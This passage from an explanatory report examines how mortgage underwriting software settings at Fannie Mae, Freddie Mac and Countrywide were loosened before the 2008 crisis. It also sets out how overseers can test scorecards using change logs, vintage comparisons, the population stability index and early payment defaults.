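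Volume limits also belong on the list, although they don't apply to any single borrower. When Fannie Mae bought subprime loans in 2006, it capped production at $5 billion. No more than 20 per cent of the balance could come from one state, and no more than 35 per cent from loans with stated income that nobody verified. Fannie Mae's *2007 Subprime Business Unit Policy Update* calls these limits hard stops. For 2007 it proposes to focus on the overall portfolio limit and to manage risk through a mix of limits, guidelines, pricing and special servicing. A hard stop works even when the risk estimates are wrong, whereas guidelines and prices depend on those estimates. Replacing hard stops with guidelines and prices may have been sensible, but it deserves the same scrutiny as a new cutoff.

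Reviewers can check whether the list is complete by applying its rules by hand to a sample of loans the firm bought. Any loan that fails these rules came in through a setting missing from the list. At Fannie Mae in 2005, this check would probably have led to the variances fairly quickly.

### Who gains from a looser setting

Suppose a lender earns $4,000 when it sells a loan, and a default costs $80,000, which the lender may have to bear in full, in part or not at all. The first figure is realistic. Morgenson (2007), in *Inside the Countrywide Lending Spree*, reports that Countrywide made 1.84 per cent on the subprime loans it sold in 2006, which comes to $4,000 on a loan of about $217,000. If p is the chance of default and s is the lender's share of the loss, the lender's expected profit is:

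4,000 − 80,000 × s × p

The lender breaks even when p equals 5 per cent divided by s.

| Lender's share of the loss | Default risk at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| All of it | 5 per cent |
| Half | 10 per cent |
| A quarter | 20 per cent |
| A tenth | 50 per cent |
| A twentieth | 100 per cent |

A lender that keeps the loan, and earns the same $4,000 from it over time, should stop approving at a default risk of 5 per cent. A lender that bears a tenth of the loss can approve loans up to a risk of 50 per cent, and one that bears a twentieth breaks even on a loan that is certain to default.

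The formula leaves out the cost of processing a loan, damage to the lender's reputation, and the possibility that buyers will stop buying its loans. It also treats s as fixed, when in practice buyers were much more likely to return a loan that defaulted early than one that defaulted later. A lender's own cutoff might therefore screen out fraud and applicants with no real chance of repaying well enough, while still approving people who would struggle to repay later.

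The profit margin also affects the default risk at which a lender breaks even. In 2004 Countrywide made 3.64 per cent on the subprime loans it sold, or about $7,900 on the same $217,000 loan. At that margin, a lender that bears a tenth of the loss breaks even at a default risk of 99 per cent. By 2006 the margin had roughly halved. The lower break-even point should have made lenders more careful, but they also needed about twice as many loans to earn what they had earned two years before. An overseer should therefore watch settings closely when margins shrink, because sales managers are then most likely to ask for more volume.

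### What a looser cutoff adds

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the scorecard sorts them into four bands. Assume for now that its estimates are right.

| Default risk | Applicants | Expected defaults | Profit if the lender bears all losses | Profit if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 500 | 5 | $1,600,000 | $1,960,000 |
| 3 per cent | 250 | 7.5 | $400,000 | $940,000 |
| 8 per cent | 150 | 12 | −$360,000 | $504,000 |
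| 15 per cent | 100 | 15 | −$800,000 | $280,000 |

If the lender approves only the first two bands, it makes 750 loans and can expect 12.5 defaults, a rate of 1.7 per cent. If it approves everyone, it makes 1,000 loans, a third more, and can expect 39.5 defaults, more than three times as many.

The average default rate hides this. The 250 added loans have 27 expected defaults, a rate of 10.8 per cent, and they lose $1.16 million, which cuts total profit from $2 million to $840,000. But the average rises only to about 4 per cent, which is still below the 5 per cent at which a lender that bears all its losses breaks even. A manager who compares those two numbers will think the looser cutoff is safe, and the business as a whole does still make money. The figure to ask for is the expected default rate on the added loans alone, because the average also includes the good loans the firm was already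 making.

The added loans bring in $784,000 for the lender that bears a tenth of the loss. Whoever guaranteed the loans or invested in them bears the other nine-tenths, about $1.94 million before counting the fees and interest they earn. Both lenders have the same applicants and the same accurate scorecard, but they have good commercial reasons to choose different cutoffs.

A higher price can make a riskier loan worth making. A lender that bears all the losses would need to charge an extra $2,400 per loan to break even on the 8 per cent band and $8,000 on the 15 per cent band. A firm that says a fee covers the added risk should be able to produce this calculation.

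### Freddie Mac's fee for Caution loans

Loan Prospector's two answers, Accept and Caution, condensed six risk classes. From safest to riskiest, these were A+, A1, A2 and A3, which were Accept, and C1 and C2, which were Caution. For Caution loans, the lender had to supply more documents and make specific promises about credit quality, on top of the human review. Judge Sullivan (2013) gives this account in *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Richard F. Syron, et al*, summarising what the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, alleged against three former Freddie Mac executives.

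According to the SEC, Freddie Mac started its A-Minus programme in October 1997. Lenders could now sell Freddie Mac C1 loans on the same terms as accepted loans if they paid an additional fee. The programme did not require a new scorecard or new class boundaries. Loans were still classed as C1, but the fee replaced the human review and extra paperwork that had followed that recommendation. A reviewer who tracked only the share of applications in the accept classes would have missed this change.

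The programme was not obviously reckless. Human reviewers had done poorly in Freddie Mac's earlier trial, so the company may have lost little by dropping their review, and a fee brings in money to offset losses. The lender's promises matter more, because a false one can give the buyer grounds to return the loan. The size of the fee also matters, as the $2,400 in the example shows.

Freddie Mac's staff knew which market they were entering. Sales material for the launch put A-minus loans at about half of all subprime loans, and a memorandum of November 1998 described the credit quality of C2 loans as subprime. In 1999 the company built a second model, Segmentor, to help Loan Prospector identify subprime loans it could buy. It gave each loan a subprime score, and loans with low scores went into C1 or C2. Further programmes followed. One of the largest, Expanded Approval, covered loans that Freddie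 Mac considered no safer than C1. Together, Expanded Approval, C1 and C2 loans grew as follows:

| Date | Value | Share of the single-family portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2005 | $75 billion | 6 per cent |
| End of 2006 | $141 billion | 10 per cent |
| Mid-2007 | $182 billion | 11 per cent |
| End of 2007 | $226 billion | 13 per cent |
| Mid-2008 | $244 billion | 14 per cent |

Here too, the added loans differed from the portfolio average. Dividing the value of the riskier classes by their share of the portfolio suggests that the whole portfolio grew from about $1.25 trillion to $1.74 trillion. The riskier classes accounted for $169 billion of that growth, or roughly a third, although they never exceeded 14 per cent of the total. Because the published shares are rounded, the true fraction could be anywhere from a quarter to a half. It is also a fraction of net growth, not of purchases,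 because older loans were being repaid throughout.

More than half of the increase came after the end of 2006, while subprime lenders were failing. Part of the reason may be that private buyers had withdrawn, leaving Freddie Mac to buy loans that would once have gone to them. If so, a firm can take on more risk without changing its own settings, because its competitors have tightened theirs.

The SEC argued that Freddie Mac's public reports in 2007 and 2008 led investors to believe that subprime loans made up only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the portfolio. The executives replied that the reports used "subprime" in a narrow sense unrelated to credit quality, and that detailed tables of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios gave investors the information they needed. In 2013 the judge let nearly all of the claims go ahead, but the case was settled in April 2015 without a trial. Under the settlement,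 the three executives could not sign certain financial reports for 12 to 24 months and had to arrange donations of $250,000, $50,000 and $10,000 to a fund set up in an earlier Freddie Mac case (SEC, 2015). Donald Bisenius, who had run credit policy, said that the deal "vindicates me completely", according to Fortune's *Ex-Freddie Mac execs settle SEC fraud lawsuit* (2015).

So no court decided whether anyone misled investors. Freddie Mac neither admitted nor denied liability, but it had promised not to contest an agreed statement of facts (SEC, 2011). The growth figures are probably still sound, because they are based on Freddie Mac's own risk classes.

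One useful test is whether managers expect a new high-risk product to take business from an existing one. If they do, the existing product is already reaching those borrowers, even if it isn't labeled high-risk. According to the ruling, Bisenius began designing a product aimed openly at subprime borrowers in April 2007, and he proposed closing A-Minus because the two would compete for the same loans. According to a summary he sponsored that June, A-Minus matched the planned product's credit risk and terms, and in some cases went further.

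### Housing goals inside the software

Fannie Mae also used the name Expanded Approval for loans aimed at people with weaker credit histories. It had about $43.3 billion of these loans at the end of 2006, according to the SEC's complaint, as reported in Legal Newsline's *SEC accuses former Fannie and Freddie execs of securities fraud*. Fannie Mae did not include them in its published subprime total of about $4.8 billion.

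The SEC also sued three Fannie Mae executives, including Daniel Mudd, who became chief executive in late 2004. The last of those cases ended in August 2016, when Mudd settled without admitting wrongdoing and Fannie Mae agreed to pay $100,000 on his behalf, as Fortune's *SEC Settles Case With Former Fannie Mae Chief Exec* (2016) reported.

In April 2006 Fannie Mae changed how Desktop Underwriter reported its results for certain borrowers who earned no more than their area's median income. The change was meant to make it easier to buy loans that counted towards the government's tougher housing goals, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Tweaks DU to Improve Affordable Housing Underwriting Recommendations* (2006). Freddie Mac followed with its own change in July. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing Goals Prompt Freddie Underwriting Changes* (2006) quotes a Freddie Mac official, Jim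 Cotton, as saying that some loans would get an accept class instead of a caution because of where the borrower lived or how much they earned. Inside Mortgage Finance expected thousands of borderline applicants to benefit.

According to Kling (2007), in *Underwriting Innovations, Constrictions*, Fannie Mae modified Desktop Underwriter a year later to end "DU boosts", which had moved loans up to a better category. These boosts probably came from the April 2006 change or something similar.

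A boost is harder to detect than a lower cutoff because it leaves the official cutoff unchanged. In the example of 1,000 applicants, automatic approval initially covers only the 1 and 3 per cent bands. If 60 of the 150 people in the 8 per cent band count towards a housing goal and a boost approves them, the lender gains 60 loans and 4.8 expected defaults, and the average default rate rises from 1.7 to 2.1 per cent. To find the boost, an overseer can group applications by estimated risk and check whether everyone in a group gets the same recommendation. Here, 60 people with an 8 per cent risk would pass and 90 would not.

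These changes are good evidence that housing goals affected the software. But they came in 2006, late in the boom, and the Freddie Mac change concerned borderline applicants, so they don't show that the goals were the main cause of looser lending.

A company may reasonably accept a lower return on some loans for a public purpose. But a boost hides the cost inside a risk grade, so people who later read the grade will think the loan is safer than it is. *Memorandum for the Record* (Morain, 2010), the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's note of an interview with Mudd, records a better idea. Mudd recalled that Fannie Mae had debated setting a budget for the cost of meeting the goals. With a budget, the 60 loans keep their 8 per cent estimate, and the firm records the expected loss as the cost of meeting its goal.

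### Pressure from the lenders

Lenders pressed Fannie Mae too, and they could take their business elsewhere. Duhigg's *Pressured to Take More Risk, Fannie Hit a Tipping Point* describes a meeting soon after Mudd became chief executive, at which Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide threatened to end their partnership unless Fannie Mae bought more of his riskier loans. "You're becoming irrelevant," Mozilo reportedly told him. Countrywide was Fannie Mae's largest supplier of loans, and Wall Street banks were willing to buy them instead.

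The story rests on two anonymous sources. When the commission asked Mudd about it in 2010, he could not remember that conversation, but he agreed that he had faced this kind of pressure from Countrywide and other customers. He also remembered Fannie Mae's market share dropping from about 55 per cent to somewhere in the 20s. But he said that some large customers had discouraged Fannie Mae from entering the subprime market, possibly because they feared the competition.

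Some of the response was to loosen terms, as in the changes to My Community Mortgage. That programme quadrupled between 2005 and 2006, and by May 2007 it had passed its total for all of 2006. A Fannie Mae vice president then called it highly subsidised and announced a surcharge of 1 per cent of the loan to slow its growth.

Fannie Mae could also charge less. Its pricing model calculated a model fee meant to cover a loan's risk, but the charged fee was what the lender agreed to pay after negotiation. Mudd accepted that the charged fee had sometimes been lower because the market would not bear more, and he recalled that the gap on newer, riskier products was an issue inside the company in 2006. A former senior executive told Duhigg that staff knew their models showed they were "charging way too little".

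Suppose the model fee for the 8 per cent band is the $2,400 from the example, on top of the usual $4,000, and a large customer bargains the $2,400 down to $1,000. Fannie Mae then expects to lose $1,400 on each loan, or $14 million on 10,000 loans, without any change to the approval rules. The loss could be larger, because Mudd also said that the new products had little history behind them and that people at the company were very unsure whether the model fee was right. Fees therefore belong in an inventory of approval settings, and an overseer should see the model fee and the fee charged side by side for each large customer.

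Mudd told the commission that Fannie Mae had asked itself why lenders were going around it. Its prices and procedures might have been driving good loans away, or it might have been losing worse loans that it was better off without. He thought both were true to some extent. If a firm can get the records, it can answer that question by tracking a sample of the loans that it declined and a competitor accepted. Without such evidence, a falling market share is a weak reason to loosen a setting.

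### Rules that lenders wrote themselves

Fannie Mae eventually gave lenders a tool, Custom DU, for setting their own underwriting rules. *Custom DU* (Krovvidy, 2008) describes it as a web-based system in which a lender's business staff write rules and publish them without changing the software. They can write separate rule sets for different products and assign them to different sales channels, and the system sends each loan to the right set.

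Automated underwriting lets a head office apply one policy across scattered branches, where it might once have relied on memos and each underwriter's reading of them. The rules are also written down, so a reviewer can inspect them.

These rules are dangerous because they are so easy to change. When a new rule needs a programmer, it usually has to wait for a software release, which gives other people a chance to ask what it is for. If a business manager can publish the rule directly, that chance is lost unless the firm deliberately restores it. Rule sets also multiply. A lender with five products and three sales channels could have 15, and brokers will tend to send more loans through the loosest ones as they learn where their loans get approved. Checking one rule set, or the average of all 15, would miss this. The reviewer needs each set's approval rate and expected default rate, and the name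 of the person who can publish changes to it.

### The cash reserves that Countrywide left out

The looser settings described so far let in loans that a firm would otherwise have refused. A setting at Countrywide's subprime unit instead made borrowers look worse. Morgenson reports that for years the unit's sales representatives used software that had no place to enter a borrower's cash reserves.

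On Freddie Mac's worksheet, five months of savings were enough to turn the earlier buyer's failing score into a pass. If the program cannot record savings, that buyer fails no matter how much is in the bank. At Countrywide, sales representatives could offer a buyer with a worse result a more expensive loan instead of a refusal, and those loans paid better.

In 2004 Countrywide made 3.64 per cent on the subprime loans it sold, compared with 0.93 per cent on prime loans, which go to borrowers with strong credit. On a $200,000 loan, that is $7,280 against $1,860. Borrowers could also pay much more for a subprime loan. A former sales representative priced a $275,000 loan for someone with a credit score of 620 at $1,829 a month through the Federal Housing Administration and $2,387 a month as a Countrywide subprime loan.

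The evidence that the input was missing comes from an internal document and a former employee, and Countrywide declined to answer the newspaper's questions. This evidence does not establish that anyone left out the reserves on purpose. A designer may have omitted the field from the start to keep the form short. But Countrywide changed the practice only in September 2006, under a campaign that an internal memo called "Do the Right Thing", and until then the company had a financial reason not to look into the omission.

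Default rates alone would probably not have exposed this, because borrowers with savings missing from the software's data should default less often than it estimates, so their loans would look like a success. A better check is to compare the fields on the application form with those the software uses, and have someone explain every gap. Reviewers can then take a sample of borrowers who got the expensive product, add the missing facts, and count how many would have qualified for the cheaper one.

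### The change log

An overseer who arrives after several years of changes will struggle to reconstruct them from memory and old presentations. The record to demand is a change log with one entry for every change to any setting on the list, including fees, variances and entry screens. At a minimum, each entry should give the reason, who asked for the change, the defaults the firm expects from it, and who approved it. This is how an entry might look for the cutoff example:

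| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Automatic approval for the 8 and 15 per cent bands, which previously went to a person |
| Reason | A large lender says that two competitors already approve these loans |
| Requester | Head of lender accounts, whose bonus depends on volume |
| Loans added | 250 per 1,000 applications, assuming that human reviewers approved none of them |
| Expected defaults on the added loans | 27, or 10.8 per cent |
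| Expected defaults on all loans | 39.5, up from 12.5 |
| Who bears the losses | Lender a tenth, guarantor and investors the rest |
| Approver | Chief risk officer, whose bonus does not depend on volume |
| Review | Compare actual with expected defaults after 12 and 24 months |

The firm has to write down the expected defaults before it makes the change. Otherwise it can claim that it roughly expected any later result. The forecast will often be wrong, partly because lenders send in more of the kinds of loans the system has begun to approve, as Fannie Mae found after it relaxed a debt-to-income rule in 2017. Even a wrong forecast is useful, because the next approver can use it to judge how far to trust the people who made it.

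Reviewers can check whether the log is complete by exporting every setting on two dates and looking for differences that have no entry. It also helps to sort the entries by reason and by whether the change loosened or tightened the setting. If competitors or customers are the recorded reason for most of the loosening, and hardly anything has ever been tightened, the log itself is evidence of objective drift.

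Each entry also needs a running total. Suppose the firm had added the extra 250 loans gradually, loosening a different setting each quarter for ten quarters and adding 25 loans and 2.7 expected defaults each time. No single change would have raised the average default rate by more than 0.3 percentage points, and each approver could honestly have called it minor. After two and a half years, the firm would have reached the same 1,000 loans and 39.5 expected defaults as if it had approved the extra loans all at once.

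## Testing whether the score still predicts default

The examples so far assume that the scorecard's estimates are right. If borrowers with an estimated default risk of 3 per cent actually default at a rate of 9 per cent, every cutoff, fee and forecast that relies on the estimate is wrong too, even if nobody has changed a setting. Before the 2000s, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, had already warned that lenders must test and maintain scoring models "with extreme care" (OCC 1997).

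### A good ranking with the wrong level

A scorecard has to rank borrowers correctly by risk and predict roughly how many will default. It can get the ranking right and the number wrong. If every band of the 1,000 applicants in the cutoff example defaulted at three times the estimated rate, the ranking would still be correct, but there would be three times as many defaults as predicted.

| Estimated default risk | Applicants | Expected defaults | Actual default rate | Actual defaults |
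|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 500 | 5 | 3 per cent | 15 |
| 3 per cent | 250 | 7.5 | 9 per cent | 22.5 |
| 8 per cent | 150 | 12 | 24 per cent | 36 |
| 15 per cent | 100 | 15 | 45 per cent | 45 |

The bands are still in perfect order, but a lender that bears all its losses and approves only the first two bands now breaks even instead of making the $2 million it expected. It earns $800,000 on the first band and loses $800,000 on the second.

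Many lenders track the ranking with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or K-S, one of the common performance measures listed in workshop slides from OCC (2006). To calculate it, an analyst sorts borrowers from riskiest to safest and finds the largest gap between the share of all defaulters counted so far and the share of all repayers. Here the gap is largest after the two riskiest bands, which contain 68 per cent of the defaulters in both cases, but 23 per cent of the repayers if the estimates are right and 19 per cent if defaults triple. K-S therefore rises from 45 to 49, and a manager who watched only this number would think the scorecard had improved.

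The models used to assign credit ratings to mortgage securities followed a similar pattern. According to Whitmore's *Anticipating market model failure*, they predicted relative default rates well for decades, then underpredicted defaults in the late 2000s.

### What a model learns while house prices rise

Suppose two people buy identical $100,000 houses, one with a $90,000 loan and the other with a $60,000 loan, and both lose their jobs two years later. If the houses are now worth $110,000, both can sell and repay. If they are worth $80,000, only the second can. Loans made while prices are rising therefore contain little information about how much a small down payment adds to the risk of default. A model fitted to them will correctly rate the first buyer as riskier, but it will underestimate the difference.

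The effect of a loan characteristic on the chance of default can change greatly within a few years. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, used records of millions of US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 to estimate how much each characteristic added to the chance of default within two years. Among loans made in 2004, buyers who put down almost nothing were an estimated 7.5 percentage points more likely to default than similar buyers who put down at least 40 per cent. The gap was 17.6 points for loans made in 2007 and only 0.9 points for loans made in 2016.

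The ranking can also become less accurate, because the weights don't all change by the same proportion. Between the 2007 and 2016 loans, the effect of the down payment shrank to about a twentieth of its size, while the effect of a very high credit score instead of a very low one shrank to about an eighth. A model fitted in good years will therefore underestimate the risk of a borrower with an excellent score and no down payment, relative to one with a poor score and a large down payment.

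### When lenders stop asking

A scorecard can also fail because lenders change how they choose borrowers. The best-known study of this, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), examines securitised subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. Over those years the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30 to almost 85 per cent.

Their argument depends on the distinction between hard and soft information. Hard information is anything a lender can document for an investor, such as a credit score. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking, for instance that the borrower's employer is about to close or that the appraisal looks inflated. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and loan-to-value ratio. A lender that keeps its loans interviews them and turns away ten, half of whom would have defaulted. Of the 90 who get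 loans, 5 per cent default, so a model fitted to these loans estimates the risk at 5 per cent.

Now suppose the lender sells its loans. Investors can't verify what the loan officer learned, so they pay the same price for any loan with that score and ratio. The interview costs money and loses ten sales, so the lender drops it. All 100 applicants get loans and 9.5 per cent default, but the model's estimate is still 5 per cent. This is an example of what economists call the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, which holds that a statistical relationship may break down once people have a reason to behave differently.

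If lenders had stopped using soft information, their interest rates should have come to depend more on the hard information. Rajan and colleagues tested this by estimating, separately for each year:

interest rate = α + β₁ × credit score + β₂ × loan-to-value ratio

These two facts explained 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14 per cent in 2000, 32 per cent in 2003 and almost 50 per cent in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 7 per cent a year for scores below 600 and about 2.5 per cent a year for higher scores. That fits the argument, because a loan officer's knowledge should matter most for borrowers who look weak on paper.

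Models began to miss many defaults. Better pricing of the risks lenders could measure would not explain this. Rajan and colleagues fitted a standard default model to loans made in 1997–2000, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They then used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors in the January 2009 version of their paper.

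| Year of loan | Average credit score | Predicted default | Actual default | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0 per cent | 16.0 per cent | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4 per cent | 14.1 per cent | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9 per cent | 11.9 per cent | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1 per cent | 13.9 per cent | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4 per cent | 21.1 per cent | 3.3 |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7 per cent | 33.2 per cent | 4.3 |

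Between 2001 and 2006, the predicted default rate fell by more than a third while the actual rate doubled. The predicted rate fell partly because average credit scores rose. The prediction error for 2006 is probably larger than measured, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of that year's loans were two years old.

The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. In 2006, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were about 70 points higher. The model's predictions also became less and less related to which borrowers defaulted, so a test of how well it ranked borrowers would have given some warning. The final version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reports the same pattern of underprediction and also finds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default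 as securitisation grew.

Two further checks support the explanation. Rajan and colleagues used the earliest loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, and the average error was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. They also found that the range of rates lenders charged people with the same score narrowed. It should have widened if cheap funding had simply let lenders accept riskier borrowers.

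The firms that rated the securities were slow to react. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 per cent, but only in November 2007.

### How much of the failure this explains

Falling house prices certainly contributed to the rise in defaults. *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults* (Mayer, Pence and Sherlund, 2008) names them as a main cause, along with smaller down payments and thinner documentation. But falling prices can't explain the errors on loans made up to 2004, because national prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

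For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year and added the actual change in state house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known. The average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points on 2005 loans, and from 15.1 to 6.1 on 2006 loans. About half the error remained, and some of that may still be due to house prices, because the model's estimate of how prices affect default came mostly from years in which prices rose.

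In a separate study, *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, An, Deng and colleagues (2012) reached a similar result. They fitted models to subprime loans made in 2003 and applied them to loans made in 2006. Even with perfect house-price forecasts, the models could underpredict defaults by over 40 per cent. Changes in the weights caused more error than bad price forecasts.

But unstable weights don't prove that securitisation was responsible. Kiefer and Mayock fitted a separate model to each year's loans from 2004 to 2016 and tested it on loans from every other year. The models kept failing even after private securitisation almost disappeared around 2008. A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2009 overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42 per cent, even when it was given the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment. Without those figures, a model fitted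 to 2006 purchase loans underpredicted defaults by 37 per cent on loans made just one year later.

Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, but it usually predicted worse than the standard model. Training on loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made the standard model more stable but did little to stabilize the random forest.

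The best evidence that lenders' behaviour mattered comes from comparing loans with full and little documentation. The two types were common in largely the same ZIP codes, so house prices were similar for both. For loans made in 2004, the average error was 5.2 percentage points with little documentation and 3.5 with full documentation. For 2006 loans, it was 20.1 and 9.8. However, there was no such gap in 2001 and 2002, when securitisation was already rising. The study also covers the whole market, not individual lenders, so it can't rule out other changes in the same years, such as more false information on applications.

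An overseer can run the same tests without settling this dispute, but the remedy depends on the cause. Analysts may be able to correct the score's weights if the economy has changed, but if lenders have stopped asking questions, someone has to resume asking them.

### First test: predicted and actual default by vintage and band

For every loan, the firm should store the default risk it estimated on the day of approval. A reviewer can then group loans by origination date and estimated risk, and compare expected with actual defaults at the same loan age, such as 12 and 24 months. The stored estimate matters because rescoring old loans with the latest model can make the firm's past predictions look more accurate than they were.

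The default rate for the whole portfolio is a poor test of whether the score still predicts default, especially at a growing lender. Suppose 2 per cent of loans default in their first year and 6 per cent in their second. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a year will have 80 defaults among its 2,000 newest loans, or 4 per cent. If it doubles this year's lending, it will have 100 defaults among 3,000 loans, or 3.3 per cent. The rate falls because more of the loans are too new to have defaulted, not because the loans are better, and it falls further the faster approval volume grows.

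Small differences may be chance. For n loans with an estimated risk of p, the typical random variation in the number of defaults is:

√(n × p × (1 − p))

With 3,000 loans and a predicted default rate of 3 per cent, the firm expects 90 defaults, give or take about nine, so 120 defaults would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. With 250 loans it expects 7.5, give or take about three, so ten defaults would be weak evidence of that. The true variation is somewhat larger, because loans in the same town tend to default together.

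The comparison should also separate loans by documentation, broker and sales channel. The average default rate for a score band can look acceptable even when one group in the band defaults far more often than estimated, as subprime loans with little documentation did.

Regular refitting helps, but less than it might seem to. The yearly refits by Rajan and colleagues still missed many defaults on the 2006 loans, even though they used two-year results for loans made in 2004 and 2005. A lender at the start of 2006 could not yet have had most of those results.

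### Second test: the shift in applicants

Defaults take time, but a change in who applies is visible at once. The usual measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each risk band with the share expected when analysts built the scorecard:

PSI = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

The expected shares below are those of the 1,000 applicants in the example.

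| Estimated default risk | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.054 |
| 3 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 0 |
| 8 per cent | 15 per cent | 22 per cent | 0.027 |
| 15 per cent | 10 per cent | 18 per cent | 0.047 |

The total is about 0.13. Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a serious shift, so this would be a moderate shift. These limits are conventions and don't directly measure losses.

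It is more useful to work out how the shift affects the business. With the old cutoff, automatic approvals fall from 750 to 600 per 1,000 applicants, and their default rate barely changes if the estimates still hold. But sales have dropped by a fifth, so someone will probably suggest loosening the cutoff. To get back to 750 loans, the lender would have to approve 150 people from the 8 per cent band. Expected defaults would rise from 12.5 before the shift to 23 on the same number of loans.

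Swapping the expected and actual shares doesn't change the index, so a value of 0.13 could equally mean that applicants have become safer. The index also doesn't detect any change within a band, so it would be exactly zero in the example where every band defaulted at three times its estimate.

The index also depends on which facts the firm tracks. Mayer and colleagues found that the median credit score on securitised subprime loans stayed at around 615 between 2003 and 2007, so an index based on scores alone would probably have shown little change. But the median loan-to-value ratio on subprime purchases, counting second mortgages, rose from 90 per cent in 2003 to 100 per cent in 2005. The firm should therefore calculate the index for each important input, including the level of documentation, as well as for the final score. Even then, the index would miss facts that never reached the lender,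 such as an undisclosed second mortgage.

### Applicants who were refused

Neither test shows how refused applicants would have performed, because they never received a loan. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* explains that analysts have to make assumptions about these applicants, and that the scoring system is weaker if those assumptions are wrong. This matters most when a firm wants to loosen its cutoff, because the firm knows least about the applicants it would newly approve.

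Suppose human reviewers used to approve only 30 of the 150 applicants in the 8 per cent band, and picked those with good savings or secure jobs. The 8 per cent estimate comes only from those 30 loans. If the other 120 applicants would default at a rate of 14 per cent, automatically approving the whole band will produce about 19 defaults instead of the expected 12. The gap could be smaller, because if reviewers chose no better than chance, as in Freddie Mac's early trial, the 30 are a fair sample. A firm needs to check whether this is true of its own reviewers.

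Some high-volume lenders have filled the gap by briefly approving everyone, with low credit limits for applicants they would normally refuse, according to BankersOnline. That works for credit cards but not for mortgages, because a buyer needs a loan large enough to buy the house. A mortgage lender could instead approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. At the $2,400 expected loss per loan from the earlier example, 50 loans from the 8 per cent band would cost $120,000. But with so few loans, the difference between four defaults and six or seven would be mostly luck. With 500 loans the lender could tell 40 defaults from 64, at an expected cost of $1.2 million, or more if the higher default rate was correct. Firms will understandably hesitate to pay that, but a firm that loosens the cutoff for everyone is also testing loans it would have refused, and on a larger scale.

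### The first missed payments

Two-year default rates arrive too late to stop a bad vintage. The sample used by Rajan and colleagues contains about 615,000 loans made in 2006, all before any 2005 loan was two years old. The first usable evidence of how borrowers behave is early payment default, when a borrower stops paying within the first few months of the loan.

Early defaults are informative because the borrower's circumstances have usually changed little since the application. Few people lose their jobs in the first three months, and house prices rarely move far. If many borrowers miss their first payments, the most likely explanations are that they could never afford the loan or that something on the application was false. For the same reason, early defaults are little help in predicting what will happen if prices fall, so a low rate doesn't prove that a vintage is safe.

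Early defaults are also rare, so a firm should compare them with a forecast, as it does for later defaults. If it expects 0.5 per cent of borrowers to default within three months, a quarter with 4,000 new loans should produce about 20 early defaults, give or take four or five. Forty would justify an immediate investigation of recent changes to settings. The firm will need several quarters of data to judge the default rate of a broker who sent in only 50 of those loans, but two or three early defaults from such a broker are reason enough to read the files.

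The team that runs the scorecard may not see these early defaults. Buyers of subprime loans could typically return any that defaulted within three months, so lenders learned of the defaults through repurchase requests, which may go to staff who handle sales or legal claims. A reviewer should ask to see those requests directly. Counting defaults in the fourth to sixth months is also useful, because a lender that must take back loans that fail by the third month has good reason to help borrowers make their first three payments.

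## Checking the data that go in

A scorecard with the right weights will still approve bad loans if it receives false information. Suppose a borrower earns $3,500 a month and would have monthly debt payments of $2,000, including the new mortgage. The debt-to-income ratio is 57 per cent, so a system with a limit of 45 per cent refuses the loan. But if the application overstates the borrower's income by 27 per cent, to $4,445, and nobody checks, the ratio falls just below the limit and the system approves the loan.

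A broker who submits many applications can learn which figures change the system's decision. Once lenders took underwriters out of most decisions, fewer people were left to question whether a figure made sense.

### Stated incomes

Lenders made stated-income loans without verifying the income that applicants declared. People in the business called these liar's loans. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil estimated how large the lies were in *Liar's Loan?* (2014), using all 721,767 loans that one large mortgage bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70 per cent of the bank's loans had reduced or no documentation, compared with 20 per cent in a broad industry database, so this bank was an extreme case.

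Jiang and colleagues did not know these borrowers' true incomes, so they estimated them from borrowers who had documented theirs. They worked out how documented income varied with credit score, age, sex, race, neighbourhood and year, and used the result to predict the incomes of borrowers with little documentation. Stated incomes exceeded the predictions by an average of 28.7 per cent, or $1,830 a month, and by a median of 20 per cent. In the example, a 20 per cent overstatement would lower the ratio only to 48 per cent, which would still lead to a refusal, while a 28.7 per cent overstatement would lower it to 44 per cent.

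The prediction explains only 7 per cent of the variation in documented incomes, so it can't show that any particular borrower lied. The average is more reliable, provided that people who skipped the paperwork did not really earn more than similar people who supplied it. That assumption is doubtful for the self-employed, who may skip the paperwork because their income is hard to document, and Jiang and colleagues excluded them.

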